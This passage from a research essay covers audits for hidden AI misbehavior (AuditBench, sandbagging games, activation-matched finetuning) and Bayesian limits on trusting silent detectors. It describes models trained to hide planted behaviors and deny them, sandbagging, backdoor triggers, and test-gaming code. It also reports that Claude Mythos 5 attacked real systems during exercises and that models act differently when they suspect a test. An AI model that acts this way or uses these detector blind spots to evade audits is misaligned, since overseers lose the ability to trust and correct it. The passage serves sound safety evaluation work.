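Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit as often as necessary. They started from Llama 3.3 70B and chose 14 behaviors, such as flattering every user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit the behavior, using either a milder or a stricter method, for a total of 56 models.

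The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It ended each audit by making ten guesses, and a language model that was given the answer checked whether any was right. In each configuration, the agent audited every model 16 times, for a total of 896 audits.

| What the agent had | Audits that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
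| Model continues many automatically generated pieces of text | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Model completes many replies begun for it | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed toward honesty | 22.3% |

Even the best configuration had a miss rate of 42%, which understates the difficulty of a real audit, where nobody knows which of the ten guesses is right, if any. Every model in the collection has a hidden behavior, so these results can't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a harmless model.

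Tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stricter training against admissions, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

#### Which behaviors the tools missed

Two detectors with the same miss rate are worth more together if they miss different models. Sheshadri and colleagues report results for two behaviors that show such a difference:

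| Planted behavior | Found by conversation only | Found with Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 audits | 41 of 64 audits |
| Withholds information that could harm animals | 60 of 64 audits | 37 of 64 audits |

Across both behaviors, the two configurations succeeded almost equally often, in 77 and 78 of 128 audits, so their averages don't show that they complement each other. Part of the difference between them comes from the agent, which questioned the model only about a third as often after reading Petri's summaries. Running two separate audits may therefore uncover more than giving one agent both kinds of evidence.

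One planted behavior was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Conversation rarely exposed it and no white-box tool helped, but the agent found it in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another when it had the model write the user's side of the conversation. The invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic. Several tools did expose another behavior, a bias against AI regulation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 audits of one model with conversation alone, in 8 and 14 with two white-box tools, and in 15 with each of two text-generating tools.

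The tools did not make up for one another on the hardest models, which had learned their behavior from conversations and been trained more strictly not to admit it. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%. Nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than conversation alone, and none did better by more than 2.1 points. This looks like a common-cause failure, in which a single cause, here the way the models were trained, makes several detectors fail together. The averages alone don't show whether every tool missed the same models.

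The planted behavior closest to the coding company's problem was writing programs that return the answers a test expects without solving the task, and presenting them as complete solutions. One white-box tool found internal features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent saw this, but asked only general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior. The measured miss rate therefore depends on both the tool and the agent using it, and a better auditor might detect more from the same evidence.

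### Models that hide what they can do

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included harmless models as well. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one could. A team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built five models, two of which did this unless their input contained a secret cue. The auditors had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use a probe for deception. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. These are their estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging:

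| Model | What it was | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the auditors were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Their one correct verdict, on Oak, was partly luck. They estimated a 75% chance that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking exercises, where it was, but a 92% chance that it was sandbagging on a set of reasoning problems, where it was not. The auditors probably overstated their confidence, because the game's rules rewarded extreme estimates.

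The detectors missed different models. The probe gave high readings on Cedar across many tests, while transcripts and prompts revealed nothing suspicious. Changing the prompt raised Oak's hacking score by 8 points, but the probe's readings were no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when it was not. Together, the detectors pointed to both sandbagging models.

At least one detector also flagged each of the three harmless models. Baobab's habitual double negatives, for instance, set off the probe. A rule that rejected any model flagged by at least one detector would have rejected all five. It would have missed nothing, but it would have been as useless as the procedure that rejects every model. The probe correctly flagged Cedar, but the auditors set the warning aside because they had no good way to tell it from the false alarms.

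The most effective method was to train a model on one correct solution and see how far its score rose. This exposed Cedar. The auditors ran out of time to try it on Oak, but it would probably have exposed that model too, since Oak's hacking score rose by 35 points when the researchers tried it after the game. Harmless models sometimes improved too, Baobab by 10 points on a science test. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training as a way to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it. They warn that models with a planted cue may be easier to correct than models whose sandbagging was not planted.

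In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other, and raised no false alarms. The two games covered ten models and one team of auditors, which Taylor and colleagues consider too few to estimate a miss rate.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

The audits described so far depend on someone asking a revealing question. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that doesn't require guessing the behavior. The auditor trains a second model, presumed clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect model's ordinary computation but not the hidden part. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for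 prompts on which the two models' activations still differ.

One suspect model had learned to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts, written without knowledge of any trigger. The group about Harry Potter in general scored about six standard deviations above the average, although its prompts did not express an obsession. An auditor who read the highest-scoring prompts would have known to investigate the model's behavior on Harry Potter.

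On all eight models with backdoors, prompts containing the trigger stood out by about seven standard deviations or more. The method also ranked the relevant prompts highly for a model that sandbagged and one that had learned to cheat on graded programming tasks. A different scanner, which looks for memorized training examples, found only weak evidence of a backdoor that the researchers had trained, so the two methods may miss different models.

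These results measure how well the method ranks prompts, so they don't give a miss rate. The researchers call a group suspicious if it scores in the top 5%, but about 26 of the 518 groups always do, even for a harmless model. They also wrote a few of the groups to resemble triggers. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, no ordinary prompt resembles it, so the method isn't expected to find it from ordinary prompts.

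### From planted behaviors to natural ones

The researchers in that study also tested released versions of two Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, for political censorship. The signal was much weaker than for any planted backdoor. For DeepSeek, neither of the two relevant groups of prompts ranked in the top ten, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed the censorship. The sample was only two models, and the researchers can't tell whether the censorship was deliberate, but the result suggests that success with planted backdoors may not carry over to released models.

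*AuditBench* provides stronger evidence that how a behavior is planted affects whether audits find it, because the same 14 behaviors appear in every group of models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the model had learned its behavior from documents and had the milder training against admitting it. The rate was 22.2% when the model had learned its behavior from conversations and had the stricter training. With the most successful tool, which had the model continue pieces of text, the agent found 87% of the behaviors in the first group but did hardly better than with conversation alone in the second.

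Natural misbehaviors could be harder to find than planted ones, because training a model on one narrow behavior tends to leave recognizable traces in its activations, while a habit acquired gradually in ordinary training may leave none. They could also be easier to find. Cedar and Oak had learned directly when to underperform, so they did not need to reason about it in writing. If a model began sandbagging without such training, its written reasoning might show this. A miss rate from an auditing game is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the miss rate for natural misbehavior.

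Some findings carry over. If the coding company plants false test reports in 50 copies of its assistant and the probe misses 30 of them, the company knows it can't rely on the probe alone. If the probe misses none, the company has learned how the probe performs on copies made that way. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on models made by many methods, since nobody knows which method produces models most like future ones.

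#### Misses on behavior that nobody planted

Researchers can also test detectors on natural misbehavior that they have already found. UK AISI used examples that people had identified by hand to test a monitor for cheating in its evaluations. UK AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower limits because the monitor may miss some cases. Examples identified by hand may be easier to detect than the rest, so the real miss rate could be higher than the measured one.

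Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed a case. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during exercises that were supposed to be simulated, and found three. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked.

Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from exercises built by one outside partner, so they are weaker evidence of how well the search finds other kinds of incidents. Claude never reviewed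 the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage did not flag.

### Released models that suspect a test

Auditing games rest on the assumption that the right question can make the hidden behavior appear during the audit. An audit of a released model may instead fail because a model that recognizes an evaluation can behave differently in it, and some of these differences cannot be detected from within the evaluation.

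In 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of being evaluated.

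Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion may be why it behaved well.

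#### How often models suspect a test

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would otherwise, so counting suspicions alone would reveal little. Anthropic measured how often this suspicion affected Claude Mythos 5.2's behavior. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores how strongly awareness of the test shaped the model's behavior. This awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema's (2026) LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

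If 1,000 such transcripts contained no misconduct, awareness of the test would have shaped some choice in about 430 of them, though that choice might have nothing to do with misconduct. cheema mainly criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how much to discount the clean transcripts.

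Outside testers have faced the same problem. According to the post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The post also reports that a later model, Mythos, recognized tests and adjusted its behavior without mentioning them in its written reasoning. Counts of how often a model recognizes tests can therefore be too low if they rely only on its written reasoning. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees the same trend in its models.

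Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write in it. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor in this way, though they call both measures imperfect. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. A miss rate measured on this year's assistant may therefore underestimate the rate on next year's.

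Tests of a finished model also come too late for some misbehavior. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught several recent incidents, which happened much earlier in development.

### What developers conclude from clean results

Anthropic words its conclusions as degrees of likelihood. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, one central claim is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it:

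| Evidence | Stated likelihood of such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

The assessment of the models themselves thus supports only "unlikely", and Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" by adding the other evidence. How much that evidence adds depends on whether the four lines of evidence could be wrong for the same reason. For example, if earlier models also behaved well because they recognized tests, the first and last lines would share an error.

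For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, which would include something like the file-name backdoor, Anthropic instead claims that the expected harm is low. That could be true even if such a misbehavior exists. Anthropic lists as limitations that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

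In August, Anthropic also raised its overall estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed the incidents in hacking exercises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 still gave the estimate as "low" in late September.

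OpenAI calls the ability to monitor its models a core pillar of its safety cases, which are its arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring, from probes to human response. OpenAI tests these layers on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits its current internal traffic. The incidents are natural but already known, and the attacks are planted, so each test has one of the weaknesses described above. The traffic audits can reveal unanticipated misses if the auditors recognize them.

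Mowshowitz reviewed the system card for Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment remains "low". But he doubts that Anthropic derives its risk ratings from its measurements by any fixed rule, writing, "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He adds that this leads to good decisions most of the time.

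## How much confidence silent detectors can justify

Given the right inputs, probability theory can turn a set of clean results into a specific level of confidence. The calculation needs very few inputs for a random sample of sessions. It needs more to combine several detectors, and the most important ones are the hardest to measure.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the coding company draws 10,000 customer sessions at random, compares each report with its test log, and finds no false report. If the assistant misreports tests in a fraction *p* of such sessions, independently, the probability of *n* clean sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the assistant misreports in fewer than 3 sessions in 10,000.

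Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a sample this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time if the true rate were above the bound. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. That probability also depends on what the company had reason to believe before it sampled anything.

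A rate of 3 in 10,000 still allows a great many false reports if the assistant is popular:

| Clean sessions | Upper bound on the rate | False reports this allows in a billion sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | One in a billion | 1 |

To show that a billion sessions will contain at most about one false report, the company would have to check three times as many sessions as it expects to sell.

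The bound also applies only to the mix of sessions in the sample. If 100 of the 10,000 sessions involved programs written in Rust, the bound for a customer who writes only Rust comes from those 100 sessions and is 3%. The sample gives no bound for a customer whose language does not appear in it.

### Limits known since 1993

Engineers who certify aircraft and reactors faced this problem long before AI coding assistants existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails, so testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take about 114 years.

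The coding company is better off, since it can run thousands of copies at once and faster than real time. Butler and Finelli accept that this can help, and give the example of a system that handles one input a month in use but takes a tenth of a second per input in testing, so it needs only 16 days of tests. But somebody also has to decide whether each output is right. A script can do that for test results, while a claim such as "this code is ready for release" may take an expert an hour to check.

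Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how long a program that has never failed will go on working. They use Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior, meaning a set of probabilities held before the test, and updates it with the results. For an observer who starts out with a particular kind of complete ignorance, the probability that a program survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

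*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

The program therefore has an even chance of running for as long as it already has. By the same reasoning, after 10,000 clean sessions, there is an even chance that the next 10,000 will be clean and about one chance in 100,000 that the next billion will be.

A more confident prior justifies more confidence after testing, but most of that confidence then comes from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants to claim an even chance of a million hours without failure after testing for only a thousand hours. To justify that claim, the engineer essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

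A good track record could justify such a belief, though slowly. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, someone who started out knowing nothing about its reliability should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the company has used the same kind of retraining on two earlier misbehaviors and it worked both times, the probability that it works on the third is 75%. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because the new case may differ from the old ones. The company would also need to know that the two earlier removals worked.

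Retraining, like any repair, can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failure. Repeated repairs also bring diminishing returns. In tests of one command and control system, engineers needed almost twelve times as much total testing to raise the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, because the common faults had shown up first and the rare ones remained.

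### Five silent detectors

Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer assigns no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. But a company that has retrained its assistant, and has five detectors to test it with, hopes the rate is exactly zero.

To estimate how much confidence the detectors' silence justifies, assume a 30% chance, before any checks, that the misbehavior survived the retraining. The track-record formula gives a similar figure, 25 to 33%, after one or two successes. Assume also that each detector misses a surviving misbehavior 20% of the time and never flags a clean model.

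If a million companies were in this position, the misbehavior would survive in 300,000 of their models. If the detectors' misses are independent, all five miss with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, so 96 of those models would pass. The 700,000 clean models would all pass too, so a model that passes still has the misbehavior with probability 96/700,096, or about 0.014%.

That result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the five detectors' misses are independent. Suppose that 5% of surviving misbehaviors evade every detector together, and that the misses are independent only in the other 95%. Then 15,000 bad models pass because of the shared failure and about 91 pass by chance. The probability that a passing model still has the misbehavior is 15,091/715,091, or about 2.1%, which is roughly 150 times the probability under full independence.

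In general, let *s* be the prior probability that the misbehavior survives, *c* the share of surviving cases that fool every detector, *m* the miss rate in the remaining cases, and *k* the number of detectors. The probability that all *k* detectors miss a surviving misbehavior is

*M* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ᵏ.

The earlier formula for a model that passes one detector still applies, with *M* as the miss rate. The probability that the misbehavior survives although all *k* detectors are silent is therefore

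*sM* / (*sM* + 1 − *s*).

As *k* grows, *m*ᵏ shrinks toward zero but *c* stays where it is. The result can therefore never fall below *sc*/(*sc* + 1 − *s*), which is 0.015/0.715, or about 2.1%:

| Silent detectors | Misbehavior survives, if misses are independent | Misbehavior survives, if 5% of cases fool every detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 2.4% |
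| 5 | 0.014% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 0.000004% | 2.1% |

The common cause raises each detector's overall miss rate from 20% to 24%. Keeping it at 20% would change the result for five detectors only from 2.11% to 2.10%.

### The input that matters most

With the common cause included, better detectors of the same kind barely help, and neither do more of them:

| Change to the example | Misbehavior survives |
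|---|---|
| None | 2.11% |
| Miss rate of 10% instead of 20% | 2.10% |
| Ten detectors instead of five | 2.10% |
| Common-cause share of 2.5% instead of 5% | 1.07% |
| Prior of 15% instead of 30% | 0.88% |

Halving the prior helps slightly more than halving the common-cause share, but the company probably knows much less about the common-cause share. If the prior could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, the result ranges from 0.6% to 7%. If the common-cause share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, the result ranges from 0.06% to 18%. For most companies, the common-cause share will be the main concern.

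False alarms also make silence weaker evidence of removal. If each detector independently flagged 10% of clean models, a clean model would pass all five only 59% of the time, and the result would rise from 2.1% to 3.5%.

### Why detectors fail together

A common-cause share of 5% may well be too low. If neither the test suite nor the judge's transcripts include a repository that triggers the file-name backdoor, those two detectors have nothing to flag. The reasoning monitor and the probe examine the assistant while it works on the same harmless inputs, and the auditors trace false reports that no longer occur. For this misbehavior, the common-cause share is close to 100% because the detectors, though their methods differ, all depend on inputs that don't trigger the backdoor.

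Detectors can also fail together even when no single cause defeats them all. Suppose half of surviving misbehaviors are easy to find and half are hard, and each detector misses 1% of the easy ones and 39% of the hard ones. The average miss rate is still 20%. Even if the misses are independent within each half, all five detectors miss 0.45% of surviving misbehaviors, 14 times as many as the simple calculation predicts. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in programs that separate teams write for the same task. When one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too.

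Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Butler and Finelli also show how far off a reliability estimate can be when it assumes, without proof, that programs fail independently. In their example, three programs vote on each action of a flight computer, and each makes an error about once in a million executions. At one execution a second, if the errors are independent, the whole system has about one chance in 100 million of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. The formula depends directly on the probability that two programs fail together, so someone has to measure it,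 which takes as much testing as measuring the reliability of the whole system.

To measure the common-cause share for its detectors, the company likewise needs to test them on models known to misbehave and count how many get past every detector. If none of 60 such models does, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 5%. A bound of 0.1% would take 3,000 models, also with none getting past. Even then, natural misbehaviors may differ from planted ones.

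An easier option is to add a detector that fails for different reasons. For example, a sixth detector that searches the weights would not depend on the test inputs, so it might catch cases that the other five miss. If it caught half of them, the probability of a surviving misbehavior would fall from 2.1% to about 1.1%. Catching only half is poor by ordinary standards, but it would lower the probability more than adding any number of detectors like the first five.

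### The worst prior an assessor can defend

The 30% prior in the example was an assumption, and a full Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible rate of false reports, such as one in a hundred or one in a million. Few people could defend such detailed beliefs. Analysts usually choose a mathematically convenient curve, and Zhao and colleagues warn that its shape adds unjustified assumptions. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on those assumptions.

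Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports. It then considers every prior consistent with those statements and reports the least favorable conclusion.

Suppose the company can defend a 70% belief that retraining removed the false reports completely, but has no idea how often they would occur if it didn't. The company wants to claim a rate of at most one in 10,000 sessions. The worst prior puts the remaining 30% on a rate just above that limit. A much higher rate would probably have shown up in testing, and a lower one would satisfy the claim. After *n* clean and independent sessions, the company's confidence in the claim is therefore at least

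0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9999ⁿ).

| Clean sessions | Least confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 86% |
| 21,000 | 95% |
| 30,000 | 98% |

A rate just above the limit is the least favorable possibility that the company's evidence doesn't rule out, though nobody has to believe that it is the actual rate.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the worst prior depends on the claim. They work out the worst case for a prediction that a program's next *m* tasks will all succeed. If the company has seen 10,000 clean sessions and asks about the next 10,000, the worst case is a misbehavior rate of about one in 12,700. A higher rate would make the clean test less likely, while a lower one would cause fewer future failures. The probability that the next 10,000 sessions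 are clean is then at least 91%, compared with the even chance we got by assuming ignorance.

For the next billion sessions, the same calculation guarantees only 70%, which is what the company believed before the test, so the test adds essentially nothing to the guarantee at that scale. A misbehavior that appears once in 50 million sessions would almost certainly not show up in the 10,000 tested, but it would almost certainly occur somewhere in the next billion.

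#### When the tests may be correlated

These calculations still treat each session as an independent trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, replace this assumption with a model that has two unknowns, the failure rate *x* and the probability λ that one failure is followed directly by another. The tests are independent if λ equals *x*, whereas if λ is 1, every test turns out like the first, and 10,000 clean tests provide no more evidence than one. A suite of a thousand tasks built from one template could have a λ close to 1 if the assistant recognizes the template.

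In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao work out what clean tests can establish when the assessor only suspects such a correlation. Let θ be the prior belief that the program is completely free of the fault, φ the prior probability that test outcomes tend to cluster, and *b* the highest acceptable failure rate. However many clean tests follow, the guaranteed confidence levels off at

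θ / (θ + (1 − *b*)φ).

With θ at 70%, φ at 1.5% and *b* at one in 10,000, the limit is 97.9%, which leaves a doubt of 2.1%. This matches the floor for the five detectors because the calculation is nearly the same. That example also had a 1.5% chance (5% of 30%) that the misbehavior had survived and every detector would stay silent.

Clean tests can reduce confidence if the assessor believes that the failure rate is very low but not zero. In one example, the assessor is 75% sure that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000 and wants to show that it is no higher than one in 10,000. As clean tests accumulate, the guaranteed confidence rises at first and later falls. After enough tests, even a good program should have failed once or twice, so an unbroken run of successes starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or the checking procedure is broken.

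A few isolated failures can support more confidence than none, because they show that failures are detectable. A company that claims complete removal can't use real failures this way, since one real false report refutes the claim. But it can plant false reports in some transcripts and confirm that its script flags them.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study logs that show when a classifier made an error but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. An analyst who tries to use such data cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. The company should therefore record which kind of error each detector made.

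### Arguments with two legs

Developers can also support one claim with two arguments of different kinds, such as a statistical test and a mathematical proof. Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument. Each leg has its own assumptions, evidence and reasoning, and developers hope that one will hold if the other fails.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) analyzes an example of a safety system that must fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. In the first leg of the safety argument, testers run the system on random demands, and an "oracle", a procedure that judges whether each response is correct, finds no failure. In the second, someone proves that the program meets its specification. With one plausible set of beliefs, adding the proof cut the doubt left after testing to a third.

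That reduction is useful, but much smaller than it would be if the legs were independent. If each leg alone left a doubt of 10%, two independent legs would leave 1%, whereas cutting the doubt to a third leaves 3.3%. The legs share a weakness, because an engineer who misunderstood what the system should do may write both a wrong specification and a wrong oracle. In the coding company's case, a script that checks the logs and a proof about the assistant's output field could both rely on a definition that counts skipped tests as passed. An assistant that reports skipped tests as successes would then satisfy both.

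Littlewood and Wright also found that a second leg can lower confidence even when its result is entirely favorable. They take no position on whether this happens with real experts and real systems, but a small example shows how it could. Among 1,000 models that pass a test, suppose that:

- 850 are clean, and the company has defined the misbehavior correctly;
- 50 misbehave, and the definition is correct;
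- 50 are clean, but the definition is too lenient;
- 50 misbehave, and the definition is too lenient.

The test alone gives 90% confidence that a model is clean. The company then attempts a proof for each model. With the correct definition, the proof succeeds for only 30% of clean models, because the method often fails to prove true claims, and never for a bad one. With the lenient definition, it always succeeds. The proof therefore succeeds for 255 models with the correct definition, all of them clean, and for all 100 with the lenient definition, of which 50 are clean. That makes 305 clean models out of 355, or 86%. Confidence falls below 90% because the proof succeeds more often when the definition is too lenient, so a success makes a lenient definition more likely.

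A more ordinary second leg of evidence adds very little confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that shows when to expect this. New evidence multiplies confidence in a claim by the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its overall probability, with both probabilities calculated given the earlier evidence. After five silent detectors, a sixth of the same kind will be silent about 99.99% of the time, so its silence raises confidence by a factor of only 1.0001. A check that everybody already expects to come back clean is hardly worth running to gain confidence.

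### Confidence in a whole safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It starts with a top claim, such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests directly on evidence. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them.

Barrett and colleagues calculated how doubts combine in one small fragment of such a case, an argument that a developer could take an AI system offline within seven days of a new type of cyberattack. Monitors would have to detect the attack within one day, staff would have to revise the safety case within the next five, and the developer would have to shut the system down within one more. Each of these three claims rests on an assumption, for example that a practice shutdown resembled a real emergency.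 The argument also assumes that the three stages follow one another without delay, so it has seven parts in all.

If all seven have to be true and they are independent, the confidence in each multiplies. For an overall confidence of 95%, each part needs a confidence *p* such that

*p*⁷ = 0.95,

which gives *p* ≈ 99.3%. A more cautious rule, which holds even when the parts are dependent, adds up the doubts. It allows each part a doubt of 5%/7, or about 0.7%, and so gives almost the same answer. Parts that are each 95% certain yield only 70% by the first rule and 65% by the second. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be extremely hard to reach for claims about future events, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts.

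These figures apply only to arguments in which every part is necessary. They also penalize thoroughness, because writing down a previously hidden assumption adds another doubt to the total. In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, withdrew their general recommendation of both rules, which they had proposed earlier. They object that the calculated confidence in the top claim is always very low and hardly depends on the argument. Their new method takes into account why a claim has several supporting parts. When the parts are different ways of establishing the same thing, combining them can raise confidence.

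The coding company's case contains both arrangements. The five detectors are alternative sources of evidence for one claim, that the false reports are gone, so each can add confidence. But the company also needs the definition of a false report to be right, the test logs to be intact, and the shipped weights to be the ones it tested. If each of these necessary conditions is 98% certain and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is only 94%. The 6% chance that at least one fails is larger than the 2.1% doubt left by the detectors.

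### Do such numbers mean anything?

Many safety engineers distrust these calculations. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence negatively and one positively. They also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, which found that the inventors of such methods usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them, and that some methods gave implausible results. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

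The objection to the five-detector calculation is that nobody measured the 30% prior or the 5% common-cause share, so the 2.1% result looks like a finding but mostly reflects two guesses. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this danger. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, engineers had serious concerns about how the rocket's seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

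But words can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently. A company that calls a surviving misbehavior "unlikely" still relies on a prior and a view about common causes, but it has not written them down, which makes them harder to challenge.

The numbers also don't have to be precise to be useful. Suppose the company's experts can agree only that the prior is between 10% and 60%, and that between 1% and 20% of surviving misbehaviors would fool every detector. With five silent detectors and a miss rate of 20%, the probability that the misbehavior survives is then between 0.1% and 23%. That range is very wide, but it can still settle some decisions:

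| Highest acceptable probability of survival | Decision |
|---|---|
| 30%, for a trial in which people check every report | Go ahead, whichever estimate is right |
| 1%, for a general release | Depends on the estimates |
| 0.01%, for use in a system where lives are at stake | Do not rely on these detectors, whichever estimate is right |

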